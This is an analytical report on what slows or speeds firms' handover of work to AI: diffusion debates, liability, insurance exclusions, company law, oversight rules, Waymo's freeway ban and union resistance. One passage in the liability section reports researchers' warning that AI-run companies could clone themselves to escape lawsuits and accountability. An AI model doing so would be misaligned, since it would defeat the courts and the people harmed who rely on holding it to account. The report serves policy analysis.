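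This reply counts against the premise that people need a long time to learn a new technology, since they can tell a language model what to do in plain language. The size of the effect is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys presumably asked different doctors about different uses. Even if the higher figure is right, organizations would still need to adapt, because all these doctors are using AI as a tool. A hospital can't reorganize its wards around ChatGPT if it doesn't know that its doctors consult it.

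AI also arrives over networks that already exist, while many factories in the 1890s had no cheap supply of electricity. This removes some of the delay in reaching users. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new AI capabilities now reach people almost instantly, but they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. The history of electricity partly supports them. Even counting only from 1899, motors took twenty years to provide half of the factories' power, and the largest gains came in the decade after that.

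A more serious objection is that AI can do the integration work itself. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't design a new factory, an AI can read ten years of the pump company's emails, describe how its buyers choose suppliers, write the software that connects stock to orders, and test a new workflow on last year's purchases. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. This challenges the slow view's central premise that complementary investment happens at human speed.

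How much time AI would save depends on how each department spends its two years. It might spend twelve months writing down procedures and building software, six months running trials with real suppliers, and six months getting managers to agree on who is responsible for what. If AI does the writing and building 20 times as fast, that part takes about 18 days, and the total falls from 24 months to less than 13. The trials still have to wait for castings to arrive, and the managers still take as long to agree. The company could let the AI settle their disagreements, but that would mean already having handed over a large part of management, which is the purpose of the reorganization.

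Another way to avoid reorganizing old departments is to start new firms without them. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes Citadel Securities' argument that a technology's ability to improve itself doesn't make firms adopt it at an accelerating rate. The "Schumpeterian displacement" in the title is another name for selection. New firms could replace slow adopters, so automation wouldn't depend on existing organizations adapting. But new firms would still need to win customers, which takes decades at past growth rates, and to know how to run an automated company. In *Looking back from 2041*, the companies without workers have no old routines to change in 2032, yet they aren't very successful.

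The AI Futures Project also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious organizations, because the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. In its scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Once laboratories have superintelligence, it could help remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. The focus on laboratories is a good answer to the claim that slow diffusion will delay superintelligence, since a laboratory doesn't have to wait for pump makers, but it is less convincing about the pump makers themselves. The group concedes that industry has more barriers, especially where firms need robots or have to refit factories, though it doesn't consider them insurmountable.

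### When the slow view would no longer apply

Despite their different forecasts, both sides expect AI to spread fairly gradually until strong AGI arrives, as industries become convinced that it is reliable and build the necessary infrastructure and workflows. Their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI is in use within a decade.

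Much of the disagreement about firms is therefore a disagreement about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They don't think a laboratory can build strong AGI by itself, because the AI would need feedback from the real world. At the time, the three forecasters on the other side had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

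Since then, Narayanan and Kapoor have put more emphasis on the conditions under which they could be wrong. Their original essay applied the argument even to a world where AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. By September 2025 they had added, in a footnote, that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In July 2026, Narayanan told a conference of AI researchers in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI. He still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) repeated that human and organizational change would limit the pace more than AI's capabilities would, and announced a new research organization to study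 such bottlenecks.

Narayanan's doubt about a sudden change seems reasonable even if strong AGI arrives soon. The pump company would still need six months of trials in each department, because castings would take just as long to arrive and test. But AI that could write the procedures and settle the arguments between managers would remove nearly all the other delays. Each department would then take about seven months instead of two years, and all five would take less than three years even if they changed one after another. The handover would take decades only if something stopped the company from starting, or from letting the AI decide.

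## Liability, company law and regulation as brakes

The law can keep a company from letting AI decide, either by making the AI's mistakes more expensive or by requiring a person to be involved. Liability matters most when a firm is about to stop checking an agent's work. Company law matters only near the end of the handover, when AI has taken over management but a person still has to sit on the board. Regulation can apply at any stage, but most current rules cover only certain decisions, such as hiring.

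### Who pays when the AI is wrong

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount later. When he took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including the chatbot, told him. The tribunal rejected this defense, according to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*. In February 2024 it awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees. It also found that he had no duty to check the chatbot's answer against the rest of the website, according to Out-Law News, which adds that the decision affects only this one case.

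In June 2026, a German court went further and held Google directly liable for its AI summaries. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements (Heaton 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google has said it will appeal.

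These rulings treat AI much as the law already treats employees. If a human buyer at the pump company orders faulty cable and a customer gets an electric shock, the company has to pay for that too. Liability therefore prevents firms from saving money by blaming the software, but it doesn't favor people over AI.

Liability can still delay the end of human checking, because it raises the cost of each error. Suppose a wrong order of cable costs the pump company $1,000 to put right, the same as a wrong order of seals, so a $20 review is worth its cost only while the error rate is above 2.5%. If one wrong order in 100 also leads to an injury and a $1 million claim, the average loss per wrong order rises to $11,000, and the company should keep checking until the error rate falls below 0.23%. If time horizons double every four months, the fall from 2.5% to 0.23% takes 14 months at a constant failure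 rate, or just over two years on METR's curve. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, it takes two to four years.

Liability could plausibly delay unsupervised agents by a year or more in work that can injure people, but hardly at all in work like ordering cardboard. This estimate is based on assumed losses, not observations of firms. The delay would end once AI improved enough to make fewer dangerous mistakes than people. A firm that kept people in charge would then pay more in claims, so liability would speed up the handover.

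The European Union's new product liability rules apply to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, so a developer has to compensate people injured by its defective AI even if it wasn't careless. Courts can presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove one. The rules cover injuries and damage to private property or data, but not a business's own losses. If a pump company's AI buys the wrong seals and the factory stops for a week, the company can't use the rules to recover its losses from the AI's supplier. The company already had to compensate customers injured by a defective pump, whether a person or an AI chose the parts. The new rules will probably do more to slow the sale of products containing AI than to discourage firms from handing their purchasing to AI.

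Liability also has little effect on a firm that can't pay. A company with $50,000 can lose only $50,000 from a $1 million claim, so it has less reason to prevent the harm. AI might make this worse. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. If a copy took over the customers while the original kept the debts, winning a lawsuit against the original would be worth little. People already do this with shell companies, but an AI could do it faster and more often.

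### Insurers stop covering AI

Most businesses don't pay large claims themselves, because they have liability insurance. Until recently, ordinary American policies covered AI's mistakes simply because nothing in them excluded AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording that most American insurers build on, has written optional clauses that exclude injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a search of state filings through July 2026 found 4,078 records of such exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were already in force. The filings allow insurers to use the clauses but don't show how many policies contain them. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions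 Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected that to become clear only as customers renewed their policies.

Insurers have good reason to be careful. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated AI inspector on a production line could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. The insurer would then face thousands of identical claims at once, having had few past losses to base its price on.

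For the pump company, an exclusion could have the same effect as the injury claims in the cable example. A wrong order costs the company about $1,000 when it is insured, and perhaps a higher premium later. Without insurance, the average cost is $11,000, and a single claim could close the company. The exclusion also puts AI at a disadvantage against a human buyer who makes just as many mistakes, because the policy still covers the human's mistakes.

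A firm may lose its insurance cover even if a person reviews the AI's work. Rosanes explains that if a builder used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job, the exclusion could apply to a later claim. The same might be true of the pump company if AI only drafted its orders and a buyer approved every one. The exclusion therefore discourages even the use of AI as a tool, and it makes no allowance for firms that supervise their agents.

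About twenty years ago, insurers began to exclude losses from hacking, and a large market in separate cyber insurance developed. Lyons sees the same pattern with AI now, but moving faster. But businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when the standard exclusions arrived, whereas Rosanes finds no policy approved by state regulators that replaces the excluded AI cover. British insurers may fill such gaps sooner, because some have started to cover AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. On this evidence, the lack of insurance could hold back small American firms for a few years, until insurers have seen enough claims to set prices. Large companies needn't wait, because they can set aside money for their own losses.

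### Why human directors don't prevent AI management

Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a machine. The rule has wide reach because more than two thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there. Many countries have similar rules. Jain, in *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, writes that India's company law depends on identifying a natural person's state of mind and holding that person to account.

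But the requirement only covers who holds the office. Directors can delegate the running of a company and rely on the reports they receive, as long as they make a good-faith effort to monitor the company. The pump company's board could meet four times a year, read the AI's reports and approve its plans. Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of its San Francisco shop without needing a new kind of company.

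The requirement for human directors could therefore last indefinitely and barely delay the handover, since an AI-run firm can have a fully human board.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks American law already allows companies with no people in them at all. He first described the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible kind of business whose owners, called members, write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern sets out four steps:

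1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

The LLC can still own property, sign contracts and sue. If nobody joins, it normally dissolves after 90 days under a model law that more than twenty states have used as the basis for their own, or after 180 days in New York. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) that the operating agreement can change both limits.

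Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objects that New York defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the same statute describes how an LLC can continue without members, and that a general definition can't override a specific rule. He also offers two workarounds in case a court disagrees. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then leave both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no, so that the members could never change anything.

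Bayern seems to have the better argument about New York's wording, though courts might still refuse to accept a company that nobody owns. Either way, the dispute has little bearing on how fast ordinary firms hand over their operations. A founder who leaves gives up the profits, but the pump company's shareholders want AI to earn money for them, and they can let it run everything while keeping their shares. The technique would be more useful to someone who wanted software to outlast its owner, or who wanted to hide who controlled it.

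### Rules that require human oversight

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep people involved. It requires developers to design "high-risk" AI so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it. Firms that use such AI must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028.

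American states have concentrated on decisions about workers. The table compares some of the main rules.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Must a person be involved? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, credit and other high-risk uses | Someone must be able to override and stop the AI | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
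| EU data protection law | Fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person | Usually; where the law allows an exception, the person can often ask for human review | In force since 2018 |
| Illinois employment law | Hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal | No, but employers must disclose their use of AI and can't use it to discriminate | In force since January 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Hiring, work assignments, pay and dismissal | No, but people can opt out or appeal in some cases | Firms must comply from January 2027 |
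| California's "No Robo Bosses" bill | Discipline and dismissal | Yes | The governor vetoed it in October 2025 |

None of these rules would prevent an AI from buying seals for the pump company. They would start to affect the company when AI began to manage people, for instance by choosing which buyer to dismiss. Even then, the AI Act generally requires that a person be able to step in, not that they approve each decision, so a firm could let an agent act without approval if a trained employee monitored it.

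The rules may also unintentionally encourage firms to replace employees with AI instead of having AI manage them. These duties apply when an AI assigns work to ten human buyers, but not when it assigns the same work to ten other AIs, so a firm can avoid much of the burden by replacing its employees.

For a company that already has a personnel department, meeting the American rules mostly means writing notices, testing for discrimination and handling appeals, which might take months. Complying with the AI Act could take longer. The postponement of its deadline weakens the brake, because firms can adopt AI in the meantime.

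### California takes Waymo off the freeways

A regulator can also reverse a handover to AI. Waymo, Google's sister company, began offering the public driverless rides on California's freeways in November 2025. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

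The department acted within a week because it could change a permit that Waymo already needed, without passing a law or proving in court that anyone had been hurt. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to freeways. In the meantime, Waymo is testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so it has gone back from using an unsupervised agent there to using a supervised one.

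Waymo was banned from California freeways despite its good average safety record. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But its cars had driven into closed work zones more than a dozen times by June, and the fixes hadn't worked. A firm that decides when to stop checking its AI's work by multiplying the error rate by the average loss could therefore misjudge its regulator, which may care more about a repeated mistake than about the average.

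The bar is narrow, since Waymo's cars still drive on city streets, and it may also be short. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May over the same problem and resumed them later in the year. The department has given no date for lifting the bar, but a delay of months seems more likely than a delay of many years if Waymo can fix how its cars recognize closures.

Most firms wouldn't face anything similar, because they don't need a permit to let AI do work such as ordering castings. Where a permit is required, it is easiest to go back to human staff early on. Waymo can put specialists back in its cars, but a hospital that had let AI run its wards for ten years might no longer have enough people who knew how to run them.

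### Approving decisions without making them

A firm can satisfy many oversight rules by employing someone who approves whatever the AI proposes. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 personnel decisions a month. If a person spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take 167 hours, about one full-time job. At five seconds each, they take 83 minutes. If the AI later makes 100,000 decisions a month, careful review needs about a hundred people, but one person can still approve them all at five seconds each. As AI does more, firms therefore have more reason to make the human role nominal.

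This has already happened with much simpler software. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed this account of its process. If the figures are right, the doctors hardly reviewed the claims.

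People who try to review AI carefully also miss many of its mistakes. In a 2023 experiment in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These doctors knew they were being studied and were not rushed.

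In a 2022 paper, legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make it easier to adopt bad algorithms by giving a false sense of safety. An oversight rule might therefore speed up a handover to AI. For example, a bank that would have hesitated to let AI decide on loans may feel safe doing so once the law accepts an employee's approval as protection from liability.

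Courts and regulators can refuse to accept a nominal human reviewer. Uber told an appeals court in Amsterdam that its employees had reviewed decisions to dismiss drivers for fraud. In April 2023, the court found that the employees' part was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. California's privacy regulations count a person as involved only if they know how to interpret the AI's output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Reviews averaging 1.2 seconds per case would be hard to defend under that definition.

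Such definitions work only if someone enforces them, usually after a worker or customer has complained. They also can't make people better at noticing errors. A reviewer could spend ten minutes checking each decision and still agree with the AI nearly every time. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the reviewer was deferring to the AI or the AI was usually right.

Making the person pay for mistakes might be more effective. In 2026, Argentina's government proposed a law for companies operated by AI. Each company would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). A promoter who could lose their house has a strong reason to check what the AI is doing. But a company might find someone who owns nothing and will sign anything for a fee, much as Bayern's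 founder could find 1,000 members.

Aviation shows that a legal requirement for human operators can last for decades without becoming a formality. Airliners have been able to land themselves in some conditions since the 1960s, yet regulators still require two pilots on large passenger jets. They also license the pilots, limit their hours and test them regularly. The pilots still have plenty to do, especially when something breaks, so the law isn't the only reason to keep them. As the technology improved, regulators let airlines drop the flight engineer from the cockpit.

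An oversight rule could delay the handover to AI for decades in a few jobs where a human has real work to do and a regulator checks that they can do it. In an office where the rule requires only a signature, it would probably delay a firm by no more than the months needed to rewrite its procedures.

### Would governments loosen their rules to attract AI-run firms?

In Critch's Production Web, a few countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and the others have to follow. Something similar has happened in company law. Large American corporations favored New Jersey until 1913, when the state tightened its rules under Governor Woodrow Wilson. Many companies then chose Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's earlier, looser law.

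Delaware is considering a new kind of business called an artificial intelligence company, with an AI agent as its legally recognized manager. The state's Secretary of State and the head of Norm Ai, which is leading the project with the state, presented the idea in Fortune (2026). A state senator has said that testing AI in corporate governance would put Delaware "ahead of other states". As of mid-November, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature, where it would need a three-fifths vote in each house to pass.

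Delaware's proposal includes some safeguards. According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, each company would have one human or corporate member, who would have to give it enough capital. A member who failed to do so, or who used the company for fraud, would lose limited liability. The companies could operate only in a supervised trial. These terms could make such a company safer to deal with than an ordinary LLC that quietly follows an AI's instructions. But Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that the draft would exempt many of the records that companies give regulators from the state's public disclosure law, so outsiders might learn little from the trial.

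Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026) describes a national AI initiative and local policies in China that support companies consisting of one person and AI. The policies make it easier to start a company with very few employees, but they don't remove people from control, because each company still has a human owner.

A single permissive state could undermine the rules on directors and members, because American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it is registered. If Delaware let an AI manage companies, a pump maker in Ohio could register there without moving its factory, and Ohio's courts would normally accept the arrangement.

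Firms can't escape liability and safety rules as easily by registering elsewhere, because these rules usually depend on where something happens. Registering in Delaware wouldn't let Waymo drive on California's freeways. Strict rules can also affect operations in other states. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, the company also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California had no authority. Competition between jurisdictions is therefore strongest in company law, which does the least to slow the handover to AI.

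Governments may weaken the other rules to attract investment. Besides postponing the AI Act's duties, the EU abandoned a proposal in 2025 that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024, although its governor worried about the effect on technology companies, and legislators postponed it before its February 2026 start date. At the time, AI provided a small part of most economies' income. As more jobs and tax revenue come to depend on AI-run firms, governments will have more to lose by restraining them.

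A government that gives in to this pressure can't remove every brake. If the Ohio pump maker put an AI in charge under Delaware law and one of its pumps gave a customer in California an electric shock, the customer could still sue, and the company's insurer could refuse to pay.

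## Resistance from workers and the public

The pump company's ten buyers can delay a handover without the help of a law. If they refuse to work until the company drops its plan for an AI buyer, nobody orders castings and the factory soon runs out. How long they can delay the plan depends mostly on what the company still needs from them.

### How ten buyers can stop a factory

In the earlier example, AI that cut purchasing wages by 80% would save the company about $1,440 a week. The buyers are only a twentieth of the staff, but every pump depends on their work. Suppose the buyers' strike stops production while the company keeps paying everyone else. Each week, the company loses $37 on each of the 1,000 pumps it can't make (the $100 price less $63 in materials and other costs) and saves only the buyers' wages of $1,800. Each week of the strike therefore costs it about $35,000, or almost six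 months of the savings from AI.

The buyers also know things the AI needs, such as which foundries deliver late. While the company is setting up the AI, they can ask for something in return for writing this down, but afterward they have much less to bargain with.

Workers also need the legal right to use these advantages. American air traffic controllers had rare skills and could ground most flights, but the law barred them from striking. When they went on strike in 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them.

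A strike stops only the work that people still do, so workers lose power as firms hand more work to AI. In 1919, a strike by about 8,000 telephone operators in New England stopped most calls in five states and won them a raise within a week. In 1983, more than 600,000 AT&T employees struck for 22 days, but machines connected most calls by then and managers filled in for the operators, so many callers hardly noticed.

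Workers may not lose power steadily. If AI places 90% of the pump company's orders but people still place every order for castings, those people can still close the factory by striking. Once AI orders the castings too and the buyers only check its work, managers can do the checking during a strike of a few weeks, or skip it. The company might then learn from a strike that it can manage without the buyers. Workers therefore do best to bargain early, for terms that will still bind the company when they can no longer shut it down.

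### The dockworkers' ban on full automation

Dockworkers on America's East and Gulf coasts have won some of the strictest limits on automation. Fortune (2025) reports that they struck for three days in the fall of 2024 before agreeing to a six-year contract. USMX's *Master Contract* binds the port employers' alliance and the International Longshoremen's Association until September 30, 2030. It bans cranes that load ships by remote control, as well as fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". The previous contract, from 2018, had a similar ban on full automation, according to FreightWaves' *ILA*, so the two contracts cover twelve years.

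In this report's terms, the dockworkers have blocked unsupervised agents but not supervised ones. A port that wants other new technology must notify the union and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If those talks fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearings. The union can therefore delay most technology by about seven months plus the length of the hearings, or longer if both sides agree.

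A port that breaks the rules has to pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Thirty-four dockworkers on the top basic wage earn about that much if each works 2,000 hours, so a port that could replace a hundred of them might choose to break the rules and pay. The union's right to withhold labor from a port that refuses to acknowledge a violation is probably a stronger deterrent.

The contract also requires at least one operator for each new semi-automated yard crane when the port is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that this is still less labor than the work would need without semi-automation. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. The employers argue that such cranes can create work, and USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024)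 describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after installing them.

Even without the ban, many East Coast terminals would probably have kept their crane operators through most of the twelve years, because automating a terminal is expensive. West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, which accepted automation in its 2008 contract, yet by 2021 only three of about a dozen container terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had automated. The ban could matter more after 2026 if AI makes automation cheaper.

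Little work seems to have left the East Coast because of the ban. Importers can send containers through Los Angeles and across the country by train, but this usually costs more. The contract also covers ports from Maine to Texas, so no port bound by it can undercut the others by dropping its crane operators.

The contract does much less to stop AI from managing a port. Managers don't belong to the union, so a port company could let AI set prices and choose customers while people still operated the cranes.

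### Hollywood writers after the 2023 strike

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't make them use it. A studio that gives a writer a draft generated by AI must disclose this and can't use the draft to reduce the writer's credit or pay. These terms remove much of what studios would save by having AI write first drafts.

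*Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (Ulaby, 2026) reports that the next negotiations took less than a month and involved no strike. According to the WGA's summary, the new contract keeps the 2023 protections until May 2030. Studios must now notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI that generates new material. The union can ask to discuss payment for the writers, but it can't veto the license.

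The writers had other priorities by 2026. Studios were making fewer shows, so fewer writers had jobs and more relied on the union's health fund while out of work. The union concentrated on rescuing the fund, and 90% of voting members approved the deal (WGA, 2026). Streaming companies had begun cutting back before AI could write a usable script, so AI was probably not the main reason for the lost jobs. But the job losses show a weakness in the writers' protections. The 2023 agreement sets a minimum number of writers for many series, but studios decide how many series to make. The agreement also doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed it, including most people who make AI videos for the internet.

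### Robots at Hyundai and AI in offices

Hyundai's workers in South Korea had less success in 2026. The company, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to put humanoid robots in its factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028, then in other factories. In June, the Korean union was preparing to threaten a strike to win protection from the robots, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*.

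Hyundai Motor's union struck for a total of 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) gives an industry estimate of 55,200 lost vehicles, worth about $1.7 billion in sales. The workers also wanted higher bonuses and a later retirement age, so robots were only part of the dispute.

Hyundai Motor's wage deal with its union raised pay and committed the company to hiring 500 technical workers by 2028. On AI, the company and the union agreed to discuss employment when Hyundai introduces new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). About 62% of voting members approved the deal, the Korean newspaper Herald Economy (2026) reported.

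Kwon and Hwang (2026), writing for the Korean news site Newsway, describe the deal as closer to a trade between job security and the speed of the factories' conversion. The union may have slowed the robots' arrival in Korea, but the reported terms don't ban the robots or set an earliest date for Hyundai to introduce them. The terms don't block any stage of delegation, and the robots will start work in Georgia, where the Korean union has no members.

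Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its voice-bot job cuts at a call center after the workers' union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. The union argued that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking team leaders to answer them. It had blocked an unsupervised agent, but it won because the AI hadn't reduced the work as expected. The union won't be able to use that argument once the bot can handle the calls.

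Office workers may also have no single decision to oppose. The union for nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University accuses the university of "passive automation", in which AI gradually shrinks the workforce without mass layoffs (Deminne, 2026, *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*). If the union is right, a contract that only banned layoffs would do little to prevent the handover. The pump company could likewise go from ten buyers to two by not replacing those who retire.

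### When breaking machines worked

English farmworkers in 1830 had no union contract, and many resorted to riots. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven machine let one worker thresh about five times as much. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate these machines, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without.

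Parishes with machines might have been more violent for some other reason, so Caprettini and Voth also compared soils. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less on heavy clay. Parishes with less clay had more machines and more riots in 1830–32, though they hadn't been more violent before. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots. The link was only a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where displaced workers could find other jobs more easily. If AI took over many kinds of work at once, fewer people could find other jobs and resistance might be stronger.

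The study doesn't measure whether the riots slowed the spread of threshing machines. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that they did, and that the machines didn't return on the old scale for years. The army had put down the riots and courts had sentenced 252 people to death, but farmers had little reason to bring the machines back. Labor was cheap, and farmers paid local taxes to support the unemployed, so a farmer who replaced workers with a machine could end up paying to support them anyway.

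The Luddites, who broke textile machines in the 1810s, were less successful. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and manufacturers kept installing machines. Textile makers sold in competitive markets and could save a lot with better machines, so they had more to lose by giving in. Resistance seems to delay a machine longest when owners gain little from the machine, which suggests that resistance will delay AI less as AI improves.

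### Public opinion

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of American respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But someone can dislike AI and still use it at work or buy from a firm that uses it.

Public opinion affects firms more when it changes a law or a permit. In January 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis outside New York City. She withdrew the plan in February because the legislature didn't support it, so a service already operating in other states was kept out. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed both. He later vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill as well.

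Unions disagree about AI. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that building workers' unions are benefiting from the boom in data centers while other unions seek protection from AI. Some union leaders who embrace AI also face opposition from their own members, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026). Politicians can therefore find union support whether they favor AI or want to restrict it.

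### Could resistance speed up the handover?

A firm that expects strikes has an extra reason to replace workers who might strike. Workers who win higher pay can also give firms more reason to replace them. The dockworkers' top basic wage rises from $39 to $63 an hour over their contract, so each job a port automates after the ban expires will save it 62% more in basic wages than at the contract's start.

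AT&T began converting to automatic exchanges on a large scale in 1919, the year of the New England strike, but the growth of cities might have led it to convert then anyway. Hyundai's plan for Georgia came before the 2026 strikes, so they can't have caused it. Hyundai may have expected trouble with its Korean union, but it had other reasons to build cars in America, including tariffs.

Whether resistance delays the handover or moves it elsewhere depends largely on whether the firm can avoid it. East Coast ports can't move their docks, and the dockworkers' contract also covers neighboring ports. Hyundai can start with robots in another country. The pump company could avoid resistance even more easily, because an AI can order seals from anywhere. A new rival that never hired buyers would have none who could strike. Office workers are therefore likely to delay the handover less than dockworkers,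 unless their agreements cover a whole industry or voters win a law that does.

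## Evidence that would tell the rival explanations apart

Suppose a survey finds that twice as many manufacturers let AI place orders without approval in 2027 as in 2026. People who attribute the handover to competition, capability thresholds or deliberate choice could all count this as support. Over that year, models would have improved, more rivals would have used them, and more executives would have decided to trust them, so any of the three could have caused the rise. Even someone who expects the handover to take decades could accept the finding, because the share might only have risen from 1% to 2%.

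To separate the explanations, researchers need cases in which the causes don't rise together, such as a firm with good AI but no rivals, or two firms with the same AI and rivals but different owners.

### What each explanation predicts

The pump company and a city's water utility both buy seals and can rent the same AI buyer, but the pump company has nine rivals and the utility has none. If competition drives the handover, the pump company should stop reviewing the AI's seal orders well before the utility does. The utility may eventually stop too, and the length of the delay indicates how much competition sped up the handover. A delay of two months would mean it made very little difference.

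Contested industries may differ from sheltered ones in other ways, such as how much of their work is digital. A better test is how firms respond when competition changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If a new tariff shuts out foreign pumps and the remaining pump makers keep dropping reviews as quickly as before, competition was probably not the cause.

Capability thresholds should produce a much narrower pattern of change. Take the earlier example of a $20 review that catches 80% of errors. If a new model cuts the error rate from 3% to 2%, review is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost at least $1,250, up from about $830. Firms should then stop reviewing orders in which a mistake would cost between those two amounts, and keep reviewing those in which it would cost more. Hospitals and banks with similar costs and error rates should do the same. Competition or an executive's enthusiasm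 would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

The change may not come immediately after the release, because firms first have to measure the new error rate, which takes longer for rare decisions than for routine ones.

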